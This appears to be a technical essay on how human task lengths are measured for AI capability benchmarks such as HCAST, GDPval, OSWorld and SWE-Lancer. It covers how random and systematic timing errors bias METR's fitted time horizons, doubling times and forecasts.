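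Despite these problems, first solve time separated easy challenges from hard ones for the models of 2024. Without hints, none of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested solved a challenge with a first solve time above 11 minutes. In their detailed results, 31 of the 88 attempts at the shorter challenges succeeded, although Zhang and colleagues write that most did. Only the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved more than half of these challenges (seven of 11).

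The 11-minute limit depended partly on the test conditions. Zhang and colleagues allowed each agent 15 steps. In the same year, the US and UK AI safety institutes allowed 100 steps for a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved a challenge with a first solve time of 75 minutes.

By 2026 the best systems could solve most of the benchmark. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a small cybersecurity model, includes earlier results on 33 of the challenges, in which the best system solved 28 within three attempts. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) warns that difficulty ratings based on human speed do not always match what models find hard. Some mismatch is likely if a challenge depends on a trick that few teams know.

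The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has since built simulated company networks for agents to attack. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on one of these networks. An expert's expected time is closer to METR's idea of task length than a winning team's time is. But the 20-hour figure is a judgement, and METR's own estimates were often wrong by a factor of two or more, even on tasks that people could finish.

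### Workers' own reports

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. The researchers recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and asked them to turn pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a legal memo, and often reference files. The professional who wrote the task reported how long the work takes in real life, and others in the same occupation checked the figure and corrected errors.

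This is an easy way to include very long tasks. The longest of the 1,320 tasks took 605 hours by this measure, or more than three and a half months of full-time work, and METR could not have timed anyone on it. Every task starts from work that someone finished, so there are no failed attempts to account for, but the method leaves out any project that the professional abandoned.

The weakness is that people reported their own times, perhaps from memory, rather than being timed. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may be too high or too low. They did use their task software to measure how long experts took to review an AI's work, and found an average of 109 minutes.

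The paper also gives two averages for the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published. Patwardhan and colleagues use the first, 404 minutes (6.7 hours), to calculate how much time AI could save. The second is 9.5 hours, with a median of 5 hours. They do not explain the difference, though the second may be an average of several people's estimates.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) measures how much valuable work AI systems produce for the energy they use. It also reports experts' times for the same 220 tasks as GDPval. Their median time without AI was 2.34 hours, less than half of GDPval's median. The paper divides each time into reading the request, using the source files, doing the work and checking it.

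The two sets of times may cover different amounts of work. Much of the effort in an ordinary job goes into finding out what the client wants and where the data are. A GDPval request contains this information, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse when they removed some of it. If the original professionals counted that effort in the times they reported, those times are too long for the task the agent receives. Someone working from the finished request should be faster, as the experts in *Joules-to-GDP* were.

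Zeinali and colleagues also have times for experts who used AI, recorded turn by turn, with separate figures for active work and waiting. These experts spent about 23% less time on average than those who worked without AI, after weighting by occupation. Different people worked with and without AI, so some of the gap could be differences in speed between people. Mixing times with and without AI in one benchmark would still be a mistake.

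The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as product animations and architectural drawings. The freelancers reported their own times, which had a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of about 29 hours. A freelancer usually knows the craft well but is new to the client, which is close to the situation METR wants to describe. However, a freelancer's hours can include messages, revisions and waiting for feedback, none of which apply to an agent that gets one complete brief.

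Success also means something different in the two benchmarks. An HCAST task has a fixed passing score, while a GDPval judge compares the agent's work with a professional's. An agent could fail a four-hour GDPval task by producing a usable report that is slightly worse than the professional's excellent one. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing entries, they most often judged the work acceptable but worse than the human's. A time horizon based on these comparisons would be shorter than one based on whether the work was usable.

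### Short timed runs and authors' estimates

OSWorld tests whether agents can operate ordinary desktop software with a mouse and keyboard, for example to change a setting or edit a slide. OSWorld also timed students who had not seen the tasks before. The median time was about two minutes, and the students succeeded on 72.36% of the tasks.

These runs are short enough to collect for a whole benchmark, and they involve real attempts. But human time captures only some of what makes the tasks hard for an agent. OSWorld found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures. People click the right button without thinking, so this difficulty adds almost nothing to the human time.

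METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, uses OSWorld's success rate to lengthen its tasks. METR imagines picking people at random, one after another, until someone succeeds, and adds up all the time they spend. If a successful attempt takes t₁ on average, a failed one takes t₀, and a share p of people succeed, the expected total is

t₁ + t₀(1 − p)/p

When successes and failures take equally long, this is t₁/p. For OSWorld, where p is 0.7236, it multiplies every length by 1.38, so a two-minute task becomes 2 minutes 46 seconds.

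METR does not apply this correction to its own suites, because many of its baseliners failed for reasons that do not affect AI models. It acknowledges that this may make horizons on its suites too short compared with those on other benchmarks. About half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, so the same correction would roughly double the lengths of typical tasks.

In Terminal-Bench, agents work through a command line, and the people who write the tasks estimate how long each would take an expert and a junior engineer. Giving both figures makes it clear that a task's length depends on who does it. But the task writers have already solved the problem and know which approaches fail, so their estimates have the same weakness as ratings by annotators who have read the fix. Different writers may also have different experts in mind. A benchmark with many contributors could reduce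 the effect of knowing the solution by having a second person estimate each task before seeing it solved.

Starace and colleagues designed PaperBench for OpenAI to test whether agents can reproduce the results of machine-learning papers from scratch. They had people who held or were studying for PhDs in machine learning attempt a few of the papers, and scored their progress against a detailed checklist. After 48 hours, the best of three attempts at each paper earned 41% of the marks on average across three papers. Like a RE-Bench baseline, this is a score for a fixed amount of time, and it doesn't show how long a complete replication would take. Using the best of three attempts sets a higher standard than METR's average score does.

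### Price as a stand-in for time

SWE-Lancer consists of about 1,400 programming jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, which paid more than $1 million in total. It reports how much money a model would have earned. Longer jobs presumably pay more, so the prices may give a rough indication of how many hours the jobs take people.

METR found no significant relationship between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1. This surprised METR because the jobs look similar to the tasks in HCAST and SWE-bench Verified, where success falls as tasks get longer. METR concluded that a "task value horizon" would probably be meaningless and recommended reporting the share of the money earned or a simple success rate instead.

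The test covered only one model, and a weak relationship could have gone undetected. But price is a flawed measure of time. A $400 job is four hours of work at $100 an hour and 16 hours at $25. Clients also pay more when they are in a hurry or when the first few freelancers turn the job down. Patwardhan and colleagues avoid these problems by multiplying the reported hours by the occupation's median wage to get a dollar value, so any error in the hours carries over to the value.

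### One task, several lengths

The table shows the effect of these conventions on a single task, a small bug fix of the kind in SWE-bench Verified's shortest band. Suppose the fix typically takes a newcomer 33 minutes, the average METR measured. The other assumptions in the table are illustrative.

| Convention | Calculation | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's band | Midpoint of 1 and 15 minutes on a log scale | 3.9 min |
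| First solve time | Fastest of 100 teams, σ = 0.78 | 5 min |
| Author's estimate | Someone who already knows the fix | 10 min |
| METR's task length | Geometric mean of successful newcomers | 33 min |
| Corrected for failures | Three-quarters of people succeed | 44 min |
| Freelancer's report | Half an hour of messages and revisions added | 1 h 3 min |
| Price | A $100 job at $50 an hour | 2 h |

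The longest figure is 31 times the shortest, or almost five doublings. An agent that succeeded on half of such tasks would have a horizon of four minutes by the first convention and two hours by the last. Each convention is reasonable for some purpose. For example, a client deciding whether to hire a freelancer may well want the figure of an hour and three minutes, which includes the messages. But a horizon means little unless the evaluator states which kind of time it is based on.

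### Putting the sources on one scale

METR's comparison from July 2025 used many of these sources together. METR wanted to know whether the trend it had found in software also appeared elsewhere, so it selected nine existing benchmarks with public scores and some way to estimate human times. It did not time any new groups of people. For several benchmarks, the lengths came from Thomas Kwa's own experience:

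| Benchmark | How METR set the lengths |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Average of two experts' times for each question |
| MATH (school competition problems) | Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right |
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | 8, 20 or 40 minutes for easy, medium or hard, from Kwa's interview practice |
| Mock AIME (mathematics exam) | Three hours divided among 15 questions, with the last taking five times as long as the first |
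| WebArena (using websites) | Records of people doing the tasks |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | Length of the video |

METR corrected the MATH and AIME lengths for failures, as it did for OSWorld. Before the correction, if the AIME lengths rise evenly on a log scale, the first question takes about 4.8 minutes and the last about 24. METR assumed that 98% of its reference test-takers would solve the first question and only 10% the last. Dividing by these success rates gives 4.9 minutes and almost four hours, which makes the last question longer than the whole exam. The corrected length is a sensible measure of the human effort needed to get one right answer, but no one spends that long on the question.

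Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which is not enough to estimate both an agent's horizon and the steepness of its curve. In those cases METR assumed that success falls as steeply as on its own suites. Its value of 0.6 per doubling of task length is the same as the β of about 0.86 in natural logarithms from earlier examples. METR then looked for the horizon h at which the average predicted success rate equals the actual score:

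score = (1/n) Σ σ(β(log h − log tᵢ))

Here n is the number of tasks and tᵢ is the length of task i. For a benchmark with three tasks of 5, 20 and 80 minutes, an agent that scores 60% has a horizon of about 36 minutes. With that horizon, its predicted success rates on the three tasks are 85%, 62% and 33%, which average 60%. For multiple-choice questions, METR also accounted for the chance of guessing correctly.

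METR tested the shortcut on its own suites, where it had full results. The horizons were always within a factor of two of the original ones, and usually within 25%. The shortcut works less well when success falls with task length at a different rate than METR assumed. On LiveCodeBench it falls much more steeply, so the shortcut converted o4-mini's high score into a horizon that was far too long. METR used results for separate difficulty levels where it could, and encourages researchers to publish results for individual tasks.

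In 2025 the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, mathematics and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

The gap between computer use and software is too large to come from differences in how people were timed. OSWorld and METR's suites both use timed attempts by people new to the tasks, and correcting for failures changes OSWorld's task lengths by a factor of only 1.38. Timing could explain the differences within the first group, however. If the LiveCodeBench times had come from someone half as fast as Kwa at programming puzzles, every horizon on that benchmark would have doubled, so it is impossible to tell from these data whether models were better at programming puzzles or at mathematics. Growth rates are safer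 to compare because an error that is the same for every task does not affect them.

The comparison also showed that human time is not useful for every benchmark. METR set a minimum slope of 0.25 per doubling, meaning that doubling a task's length must raise the odds of failure by at least 28%. It left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models fell below this slope, as happened with Video-MME. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of that benchmark's questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, which would imply a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. A video's length does not measure how long a person needs to answer a question, since a viewer can skip to the relevant part. METR found no readily available human times for such questions, so it could not check whether human times would have worked better.

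Success falls more steeply with task length on LiveCodeBench than on METR's suites, and the reason is unclear. Kwa estimated that the hard LiveCodeBench puzzles take people five times as long as the easy ones. They would have to take about 40 times as long for the slopes to match. METR thinks this unlikely and suspects that the hard puzzles are difficult in ways that do not take people much longer. Timing a few programmers on puzzles from each level would show how much of the difference in slope comes from Kwa's estimates.

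## Random timing errors and the fitted horizon

METR's task lengths contain large random errors, about 0.78 on the logarithmic scale for a single baseline and about 1.05 for an estimate. These errors distort the fitted curve in a predictable way, raising the 50% horizons of the strongest agents and lowering most 80% horizons. Although some lengths are too long and others too short, the errors do not cancel out across the 228 tasks in TH1.1.

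### Why the errors do not cancel

Luck in an agent's results mostly cancels out. An agent that is lucky on one two-hour task and unlucky on another still has about the right success rate at two hours. Luck moves points up or down on the graph, and the fitted curve runs through the middle of them.

Errors in task lengths move points sideways on the plot of success rate against task length. If METR records a two-hour task as eight hours, an easier task joins the eight-hour group and raises its success rate. Recording an eight-hour task as two hours lowers the two-hour group's success rate, because it adds a harder task. Both errors bring the two groups' success rates closer together and so flatten the fitted curve, an effect statisticians call *attenuation*.

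The size of the effect follows from a simple model. Suppose the logarithms of the true task lengths are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. Each recorded log length is the true one plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation u. Among tasks with a recorded log length of w, the true log lengths average

m + λ(w − m), where λ = s²/(s² + u²)

With perfect timing, λ is 1 and the recorded lengths are right. As the errors grow, λ falls towards 0. The true lengths then lie closer to the centre of the suite than the recorded ones, because a normal distribution has more tasks near its centre than far from it. For example, a task recorded as 16 hours is more likely to be an overestimated eight-hour task than an underestimated 32-hour one.

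If we assume, for illustration, that s is 1.7 and the centre of the suite is one hour, 80% of tasks take between about 7 minutes and 9 hours. With two baselines per task, u is 0.78/√2, or 0.55, and λ is 0.90. With estimates only, u is 1.05 and λ is 0.72.

| Recorded length | Typical true length, two baselines | Typical true length, estimate only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 min | 5.2 min | 8.4 min |
| 1 h | 1 h | 1 h |
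| 4 h | 3 h 30 min | 2 h 44 min |
| 16 h | 12 h 17 min | 7 h 26 min |

A task estimated at 16 hours would typically take people less than 8 hours, even though the researchers in this example don't tend to overestimate.

### The effect on 50% horizons

An agent with a true horizon of h succeeds half the time on tasks whose true length is h. The evaluator sees only recorded lengths, so the measured horizon is the recorded length at which the agent succeeds half the time. In the simple model, this happens where the true log lengths average log h. Setting m + λ(w − m) equal to log h and solving for w gives the measured log horizon:

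m + (log h − m)/λ

Because λ is less than 1, the measured horizon is further from the centre of the suite than the true one. Horizons above the centre come out too long and those below it too short. The ratio of the measured horizon to the true one is

exp((log h − m) × u²/s²)

If the centre is one hour, an agent two log units above it has a true horizon of 7 hours 23 minutes. With estimates only, its measured horizon is 15 hours 51 minutes, more than twice the true value. With two baselines per task, the measured horizon is 9 hours 7 minutes, which is 23% too long. Four baselines per task would reduce the excess to 11%.

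These results depend heavily on s, the assumed spread of task lengths. If s were 1.2, the horizon of an agent two log units above the centre would be 53% too long with two baselines per task, and 4.6 times too long with estimates. If s were 2.5, it would be only 10% and 42% too long. Timing errors therefore bias the horizon less in a suite that covers a wide range of lengths. Adding long tasks also moves the centre of the suite towards the horizons of the strongest agents, so the TH2 tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November may reduce this bias even though their lengths are estimates.

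Unlike in the simple model, the error in METR's suite varies with task length, because METR timed people on all the shortest tasks but only estimated the lengths of most of the longest ones. The leading agents' horizons are in the range where task lengths are least accurate.

Anything else that flattens the curve should move horizons in the same directions. Until March 2026, for example, METR's software mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too flat. According to METR's note on modelling assumptions, the mistake tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Correcting it shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

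In another test, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. This improved the results but lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. Some of those failures could be due to timing errors, if the tasks take people much longer than 15 minutes. Others are probably occasional mistakes on easy work, which better timing would not remove.

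### Why 80% horizons fall

Near the 50% point, an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size change the success rate by equal and opposite amounts, but at 80% the amounts differ because the curve levels off as success approaches 100%.

The agent in the earlier example has a two-hour horizon and a slope β of 0.86, so it should succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks. Suppose METR records two tasks as 24 minutes, but one really takes 6 minutes and the other 96. The agent has a 93% chance of success on the shorter task and a 55% chance on the longer one, for an average of 74%. The average falls below 80% because the easier task can raise it less than the harder one can lower it. With errors like these, the agent averages 80% only at recorded lengths shorter than 24 minutes.

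The next table applies this to three agents, using the same illustrative suite and a true β of 0.86. The 80% figures use a standard approximation for averaging a logistic curve over normal errors.

| Agent and horizon | True | Two baselines per task | Estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 50% | 7 h 23 min | 9 h 7 min | 15 h 51 min |
| Strong, 80% | 1 h 28 min | 1 h 27 min | 1 h 23 min |
| Middling, 50% | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h |
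| Middling, 80% | 12 min | 9.5 min | 5.2 min |
| Weak, 50% | 8.1 min | 6.6 min | 3.8 min |
| Weak, 80% | 1.6 min | 1.0 min | 0.3 min |

The strong agent's 80% horizon hardly changes. The flatter slope widens the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons, but a rise in its 50% horizon nearly offsets this. For the middling agent, only the gap changes, so its 80% horizon falls by a fifth or more. The last two rows exaggerate the problem for weak agents in METR's suite, where the lengths of the shortest tasks are much more accurate.

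By flattening the slope, timing errors could also hide evidence against a constant risk of failure per minute. A slope above 1 would rule out a constant risk, which Zhao showed to be compatible with shallower curves. In the illustrative suite with estimated lengths, an agent with a true slope of 1.2 would have a measured slope of only about 0.73.

### Measuring the effect by adding more noise

METR cannot remove the errors from its task lengths, but it can add more and see what happens. In March 2026 it used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which has four steps:

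1. Estimate how much error the task lengths already contain. METR used a variance of 0.78²/n for a task with n successful baselines and 1.05² for an estimate. It treated the SWAA lengths as exact.
2. Add random errors with k times that variance, and repeat this to create 200 altered datasets for each value of k.
3. Calculate the time horizons again from each altered dataset.
4. Fit a curve that shows how the horizon changes with k, and extend it back to k = −1.

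Adding k times the existing variance gives a total of (1 + k) times the original. The total is zero at k = −1, so the curve's value there estimates what the horizon would be with perfect timing.

METR assumed that each unit of added error multiplies the horizon by the same factor, which is exactly true in the simple model. With two baselines per task, the strong agent's measured horizon is 9.1 hours. Doubling the error variance raises the horizon to 11.3 hours, and tripling it raises the horizon to 13.9. Each step is a 23% increase, so dividing 9.1 by 1.23 gives the true horizon of 7.4 hours.

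METR concluded that correcting for timing errors could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by roughly 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. It thought 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%, with anything from 0 to 50% possible. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction made no substantial difference to 50% horizons.

The simple model would predict a 30% reduction for an agent two log units above the centre if u were about 0.72. That value of u is between the 0.55 for two baselines and the 1.05 for estimates, which seems reasonable for a suite that contains both. The agreement is only rough, because the value of 1.7 for s was an assumption.

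METR applied the correction to several versions of its analysis for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Type of curve | Corrected 50% horizon | Change | Corrected 80% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min | +9% |
| Logistic with success capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 1 h 25 min | +11% |
| Weibull, from survival analysis | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 1 h 14 min | +9% |
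| Logistic with the same slope for all models | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 1 h 30 min | −6% |

Judging by the last row, timing errors may have caused much of the original disagreement between the shared-slope and standard analyses. Before the correction, the shared-slope analysis gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, while the standard one gave 12 hours. After the correction, the two results differ by only 13 minutes.

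Sharing the slope probably helps because the errors are concentrated among the long tasks. These tasks strongly affect the slope for Opus 4.6 but have less effect on the slope for all the models together. If every task had the same error, as in the simple model, a shared slope would not help, because it would be too flat for every model. In METR's tests, a shared slope also predicted results on unseen task families better than separate slopes did. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 11 of their 12 measures. A shared slope would be a sensible default even for evaluators who do not trust SIMEX.

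### Why the correction is so uncertain

SIMEX has to extend a curve beyond the data, because METR can create datasets with more error than the real one but not with less. Different curves can fit the results from the noisier datasets about equally well and still give different estimates at k = −1.

In the standard analysis, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours. A 36% reduction from removing timing errors implies that doubling the error variance raises the horizon by about 57% on average, to almost 19 hours. If the horizon grows exponentially with error variance, as METR assumed, it is 7.6 hours with perfect timing. A straight line through the same two points gives 5.2 hours.

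The result also depends on how large the errors are. If METR did not remove the baselines' own noise when it checked its estimates, the error of an estimate could be as low as 0.70. Tomas Korenblit, an undergraduate who has built a statistical model of METR's timing errors, uses about 1.25. He based this on a recollection by Alexander Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March note, that only 60% of estimates were within a factor of three of the baselines. If nearly all the distortion comes from estimated lengths, the corrected horizon of Opus 4.6 would be about 9.8 hours with an error of 0.70 and about 6.3 hours with an error of 1.25.

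The effect also depends on the kind of error. SIMEX assumes that estimates scatter evenly around the true length. A cautious researcher might instead allow for their uncertainty and avoid extreme guesses. If they did this perfectly, true lengths would scatter evenly around the estimates, and tasks estimated at 16 hours would typically take 16 hours. Statisticians call these *Berkson errors*. They still lower 80% horizons, but in the simple model they leave 50% horizons unchanged. METR's researchers are probably somewhere in between. In Anthropic's data, developers' longest estimates were typically too long, which suggests that people do not fully allow for their uncertainty.

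Finally, SIMEX estimates the average effect of errors like METR's, but the real suite contains only one set of errors. When METR added as much error to the Opus 4.6 data as it thought was already there, the middle 95% of simulated datasets ranged from no change in the horizon to a 150% increase. If the original errors had effects in the same range, removing them would reduce the horizon by 0 to 60%, which matches the range METR gives. More simulations would make the average more precise, but would not show where in this range the real suite falls.

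### Capping the longest tasks at eight hours

In a much simpler test, METR also lowered every task length above eight hours to eight hours and refitted the curves. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%, while older models' horizons and 80% horizons changed less.

The cap makes sense if the main worry is a few extreme overestimates. A three-hour task estimated at 30 hours counts as eight, so it distorts the fit much less. Some models still had 50% horizons above eight hours, because their fitted success rate was above 50% even at the longest remaining length. METR took this as a sign that extreme overestimates were not producing the long horizons.

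However, the 10 to 15% reduction does not bound the bias. The cap does not correct a two-hour task recorded as six hours, and there may be many such errors. It also shortens tasks that really do take 20 hours, which lowers horizons even though the original lengths were right. The capped horizons could therefore be too high or too low.

### What the confidence intervals leave out

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random, allowing the same family to appear more than once, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It fits a curve to each resample, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for the 2025 paper.

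A task that METR recorded as 16 hours counts as 16 hours in every resample that includes it. The procedure therefore accounts for uncertainty from which tasks METR chose, but not from which people it timed on them.

The intervals partly reflect timing errors, because a badly overestimated task appears in some resamples and not in others, which adds to the variation between them. But every resample draws on the same errors, and the longest recorded lengths are mostly too long. This shifts the whole interval upwards for a strong agent, along with the estimate.

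In TH1.1, METR reports that the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon under the old suite to 2.3 times under the new one, because the new suite had more tasks, especially long ones. None of the added long tasks had a baseline. The bootstrap treats an estimated length as if it were as reliable as the average of ten baselines, so METR could narrow its intervals by adding tasks that nobody had timed.

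Testing more agents would not solve this, because they all attempt the same tasks with the same recorded lengths. If a few of the tasks recorded as long actually take people much less time, every strong agent's fitted horizon will be too long. Because agents of similar ability share this error, comparisons between them are more reliable than their individual horizons.

To test their forecast of when agents would reach a one-month horizon, Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task length by a random factor based on the observed spread of baseline times. Like the first half of SIMEX, this shows how much results vary when someone adds errors to the data, but it does not correct for the errors already there. Widening the intervals, as ErnestScribbler did by 14% to account for uncertainty in human times, does not correct for them either. A wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, but it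 can still be centred on the wrong value.

### Treating true task lengths as unknown

A more complete solution is a *latent-variable model*, which treats each task's true length as an unknown quantity and estimates it together with the agents' abilities. For task i, with true log length xᵢ, such a model could have three parts:

log Tᵢⱼ = xᵢ + eᵢⱼ

log Eᵢ = xᵢ + gᵢ

dᵢ = a + b xᵢ + rᵢ

Tᵢⱼ is the time of the jth successful baseliner, and eᵢⱼ is how far that person's log time is from the true log length. Eᵢ is a researcher's estimate, if there is one, and gᵢ is its error. The last line gives dᵢ, the task's difficulty for AI, which depends on the true length and on rᵢ. The rᵢ term allows for tasks that are unusually easy or hard for agents given how long they take people. The agents' results provide the evidence about dᵢ.

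The model would widen the intervals for agents whose horizons depend on poorly timed tasks. It would also pull extreme recorded lengths towards the centre, most strongly for tasks whose lengths were only estimated.

Timing errors are hard to tell apart from real differences between tasks. Suppose METR records a task as four hours and nearly every agent completes it. Perhaps the only baseliner was slow and the task normally takes an hour, or perhaps it does take people four hours but happens to suit AI. We can't tell which from a single recorded time. If three more people also take about four hours, the second explanation becomes much more likely.

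A model therefore needs the individual baseline times, not just their average. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) built a model like the one in the last line above, but treated the recorded lengths as exact because he did not have all the raw data. He warns that this makes his intervals too narrow and could be "a big deal". He adds that with only one length per task, a model of the timing errors would mostly reflect the researcher's starting assumptions.

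The omission particularly affects his 80% horizons. Moss found that tasks of the same recorded length vary greatly in difficulty for AI. When he averaged over this variation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. But in his model, every timing error appears as a difference in difficulty. If a one-hour task is recorded as taking four hours, it appears to be a four-hour task that is unusually easy for AI. Moss expects that modelling the human times properly would reduce the effect.

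Barry built a similar model that handled baselined and estimated tasks separately and used only the baselined ones to define the horizon. For recent leading AI models, his 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. The two statistical models also differ in other ways, so timing errors may not explain the whole disagreement. Still, their results fall on opposite sides of METR's, and Barry thought the treatment of estimated lengths was the likely reason.

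Korenblit found the individual times in METR's public data and used them to add timing errors to Moss's model. In his analysis, extreme times were more common than a log-normal distribution predicts, and a distribution with more extreme values fitted clearly better, though METR had judged the log-normal fit reasonable. If Korenblit is right, most task lengths are more accurate than σ = 0.78 suggests, but a few are much less accurate. Several baselines for each long task would then be even more valuable, since one extreme time can badly distort an average of two.

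Korenblit also increased the assumed error of estimated lengths from 0.8 to 1.25 and reports that this did not change much. His short account does not give horizons for individual models, so it does not show whether the change affected the strongest models, where SIMEX found the largest effect. His result is therefore at most weak evidence that METR's concern about its estimates is exaggerated.

Unlike SIMEX, latent-variable models normally use the agents' results as well as the human times to estimate a task's true length. If agents easily complete a task recorded as 20 hours, the model will tend to lower its estimate of the task's length. This is reasonable if human time predicts AI difficulty well, but it makes the estimates of human time depend partly on AI performance, as a language model's time estimates can. Researchers could prevent this by estimating the lengths from human data alone,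 then fitting the agents' curves many times with different plausible lengths for each task. They would lose some precision, but the lengths would still measure how long the tasks take people.

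## Systematic timing errors and the doubling time

Some timing errors bias measured task lengths in one direction, and evaluators cannot average these away by timing more people of the same kind. If such an error is the same percentage for short and long tasks, it shifts every agent's horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. If the percentage grows with task length, the error also changes the doubling time.

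### Errors that affect every task equally

If METR's baseliners all took twice as long as the professionals a reader has in mind, a rise in the true horizon from 1 to 8 hours would be measured as a rise from 2 to 16 hours. Both are three doublings over the same period, so the doubling time is the same.

The error does change forecasts. An agent with a measured horizon of 16 hours really has one of 8, so agents will reach any given horizon one doubling time later than the trend suggests. The delay is 207 days at the rate in the 2025 paper and 131 days at the TH1.1 rate. Kwa and colleagues write that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, in under a decade agents would be able to do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or a delay of 1.9 years at their doubling time.

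The 80% horizons illustrate the same arithmetic. They are much shorter than the 50% horizons but double at nearly the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207.

### Errors that grow with task length

Suppose the recorded length r depends on the true length t like this:

r = c · t^γ

An agent with a true horizon of h then has a measured horizon of c · h^γ. In logarithms to base 2,

log₂(measured horizon) = log₂ c + γ log₂ h

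If the true horizon doubles every D days, log₂ h rises by 1 in that time and the base-2 logarithm of the measured horizon rises by γ. The measured doubling time is therefore D/γ, regardless of the constant c. A γ above 1 exaggerates the length of long tasks relative to short ones, which makes progress look faster than it is. A γ below 1 makes it look slower.

If the error rises steadily from nothing to a factor of e while true lengths grow by a factor of R, then

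γ = 1 + log e / log R

If a timing error grows to a factor of two over a 10,000-fold range of task lengths, γ is 1.075 and the measured doubling time is 7% too short. A true doubling time of 200 days would appear as 186. If the same error builds up within a single tenfold range, γ is 1.30 and the measured doubling time is 23% too short, so 200 days would appear as 154.

The next table applies this to some of the biases from earlier sections, using the same illustrative figures.

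| Bias | True lengths | Recorded lengths | γ | 200 days appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four minutes of reading in every baseline | 6 min and 2 h | 10 min and 2 h 4 min | 0.84 | 238 days |
| Faster people do the long tasks | 10 min and 8 h | 10 min and 4.3 h | 0.84 | 238 days |
| Eight-hour limit, failures left out | 4 h and 16 h | 3.1 h and 5.2 h | 0.38 | about 530 days |
| Long tasks estimated at twice their length | 1 h and 10 h | 1 h and 20 h | 1.30 | 154 days |

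Most of these biases make progress look slower. The time limit has by far the largest effect, but it affects only tasks that METR timed, and METR instead estimated how long most of its longest tasks take. Attenuation from random errors makes progress look faster, because it raises strong agents' horizons and lowers weak agents'.

An error that grows with task length also distorts forecasts through both the current horizon and the trend. Suppose an agent's measured horizon is 16 hours and the measured doubling time is 131 days. The agent would then reach a one-month horizon (167 hours) in 443 days. If the times for long tasks are overestimated as in the last row of the table, the true horizon is 8 hours, the true doubling time is 170 days, and the one-month horizon is 747 days away.

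### The long-run trend

Kwa and colleagues tested how much various sources of uncertainty affect their forecast of when agents will reach a one-month horizon. For each source, they altered their data at random 10,000 times and recalculated the date. They varied which tasks, runs and models the data included, changed the regression settings, and added random noise to the human times.

The overall central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa reports that adding noise to the human times had minimal impact. But the test uses a separate random factor for each task, so in a typical simulation the times for some long tasks increase and others decrease. It cannot show what would happen if the times for most long tasks were too high.

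Kwa's argument that systematic timing errors matter little across a 10,000-fold range of task lengths holds up for the long-run trend. Horizons rose by a factor of about 3,300 between GPT-2 and o3. If o3's horizon were overstated by a factor of two relative to GPT-2's, the true doubling time would be about 226 days instead of 207, which is still within the paper's confidence interval. For the true doubling time to be ten months, that factor would have to be about 13.

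The shortest tasks also need careful timing. Kwa considers uncertainty about whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds harmless. If we used only GPT-2 and o3 to calculate the doubling time, it would be about 165 days with the shorter horizon and 203 days with the longer one. Including the models in between reduces the difference, and either figure supports the conclusion that horizons double in well under a year.

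METR also timed tasks of less than a minute differently from longer ones. If this made all the longer tasks look twice as long relative to the short ones, the long-run doubling time would change by up to the same 19 days. The trend since 2023 would hardly change, because leading models' horizons were already above a minute by then.

### The acceleration in 2025

Tom Cunningham worries that METR may consistently over- or underestimate how long its longer tasks take, and so misjudge the acceleration of 2025. His concern applies to a much narrower range of task lengths.

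The acceleration is fairly small. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the horizon rose from 39 to 137 minutes, or 1.8 doublings in eight months. At the 2024 rate, it would have reached about 98 minutes. The difference between the two years would therefore disappear if GPT-5's horizon were overestimated by only 40% relative to o1's.

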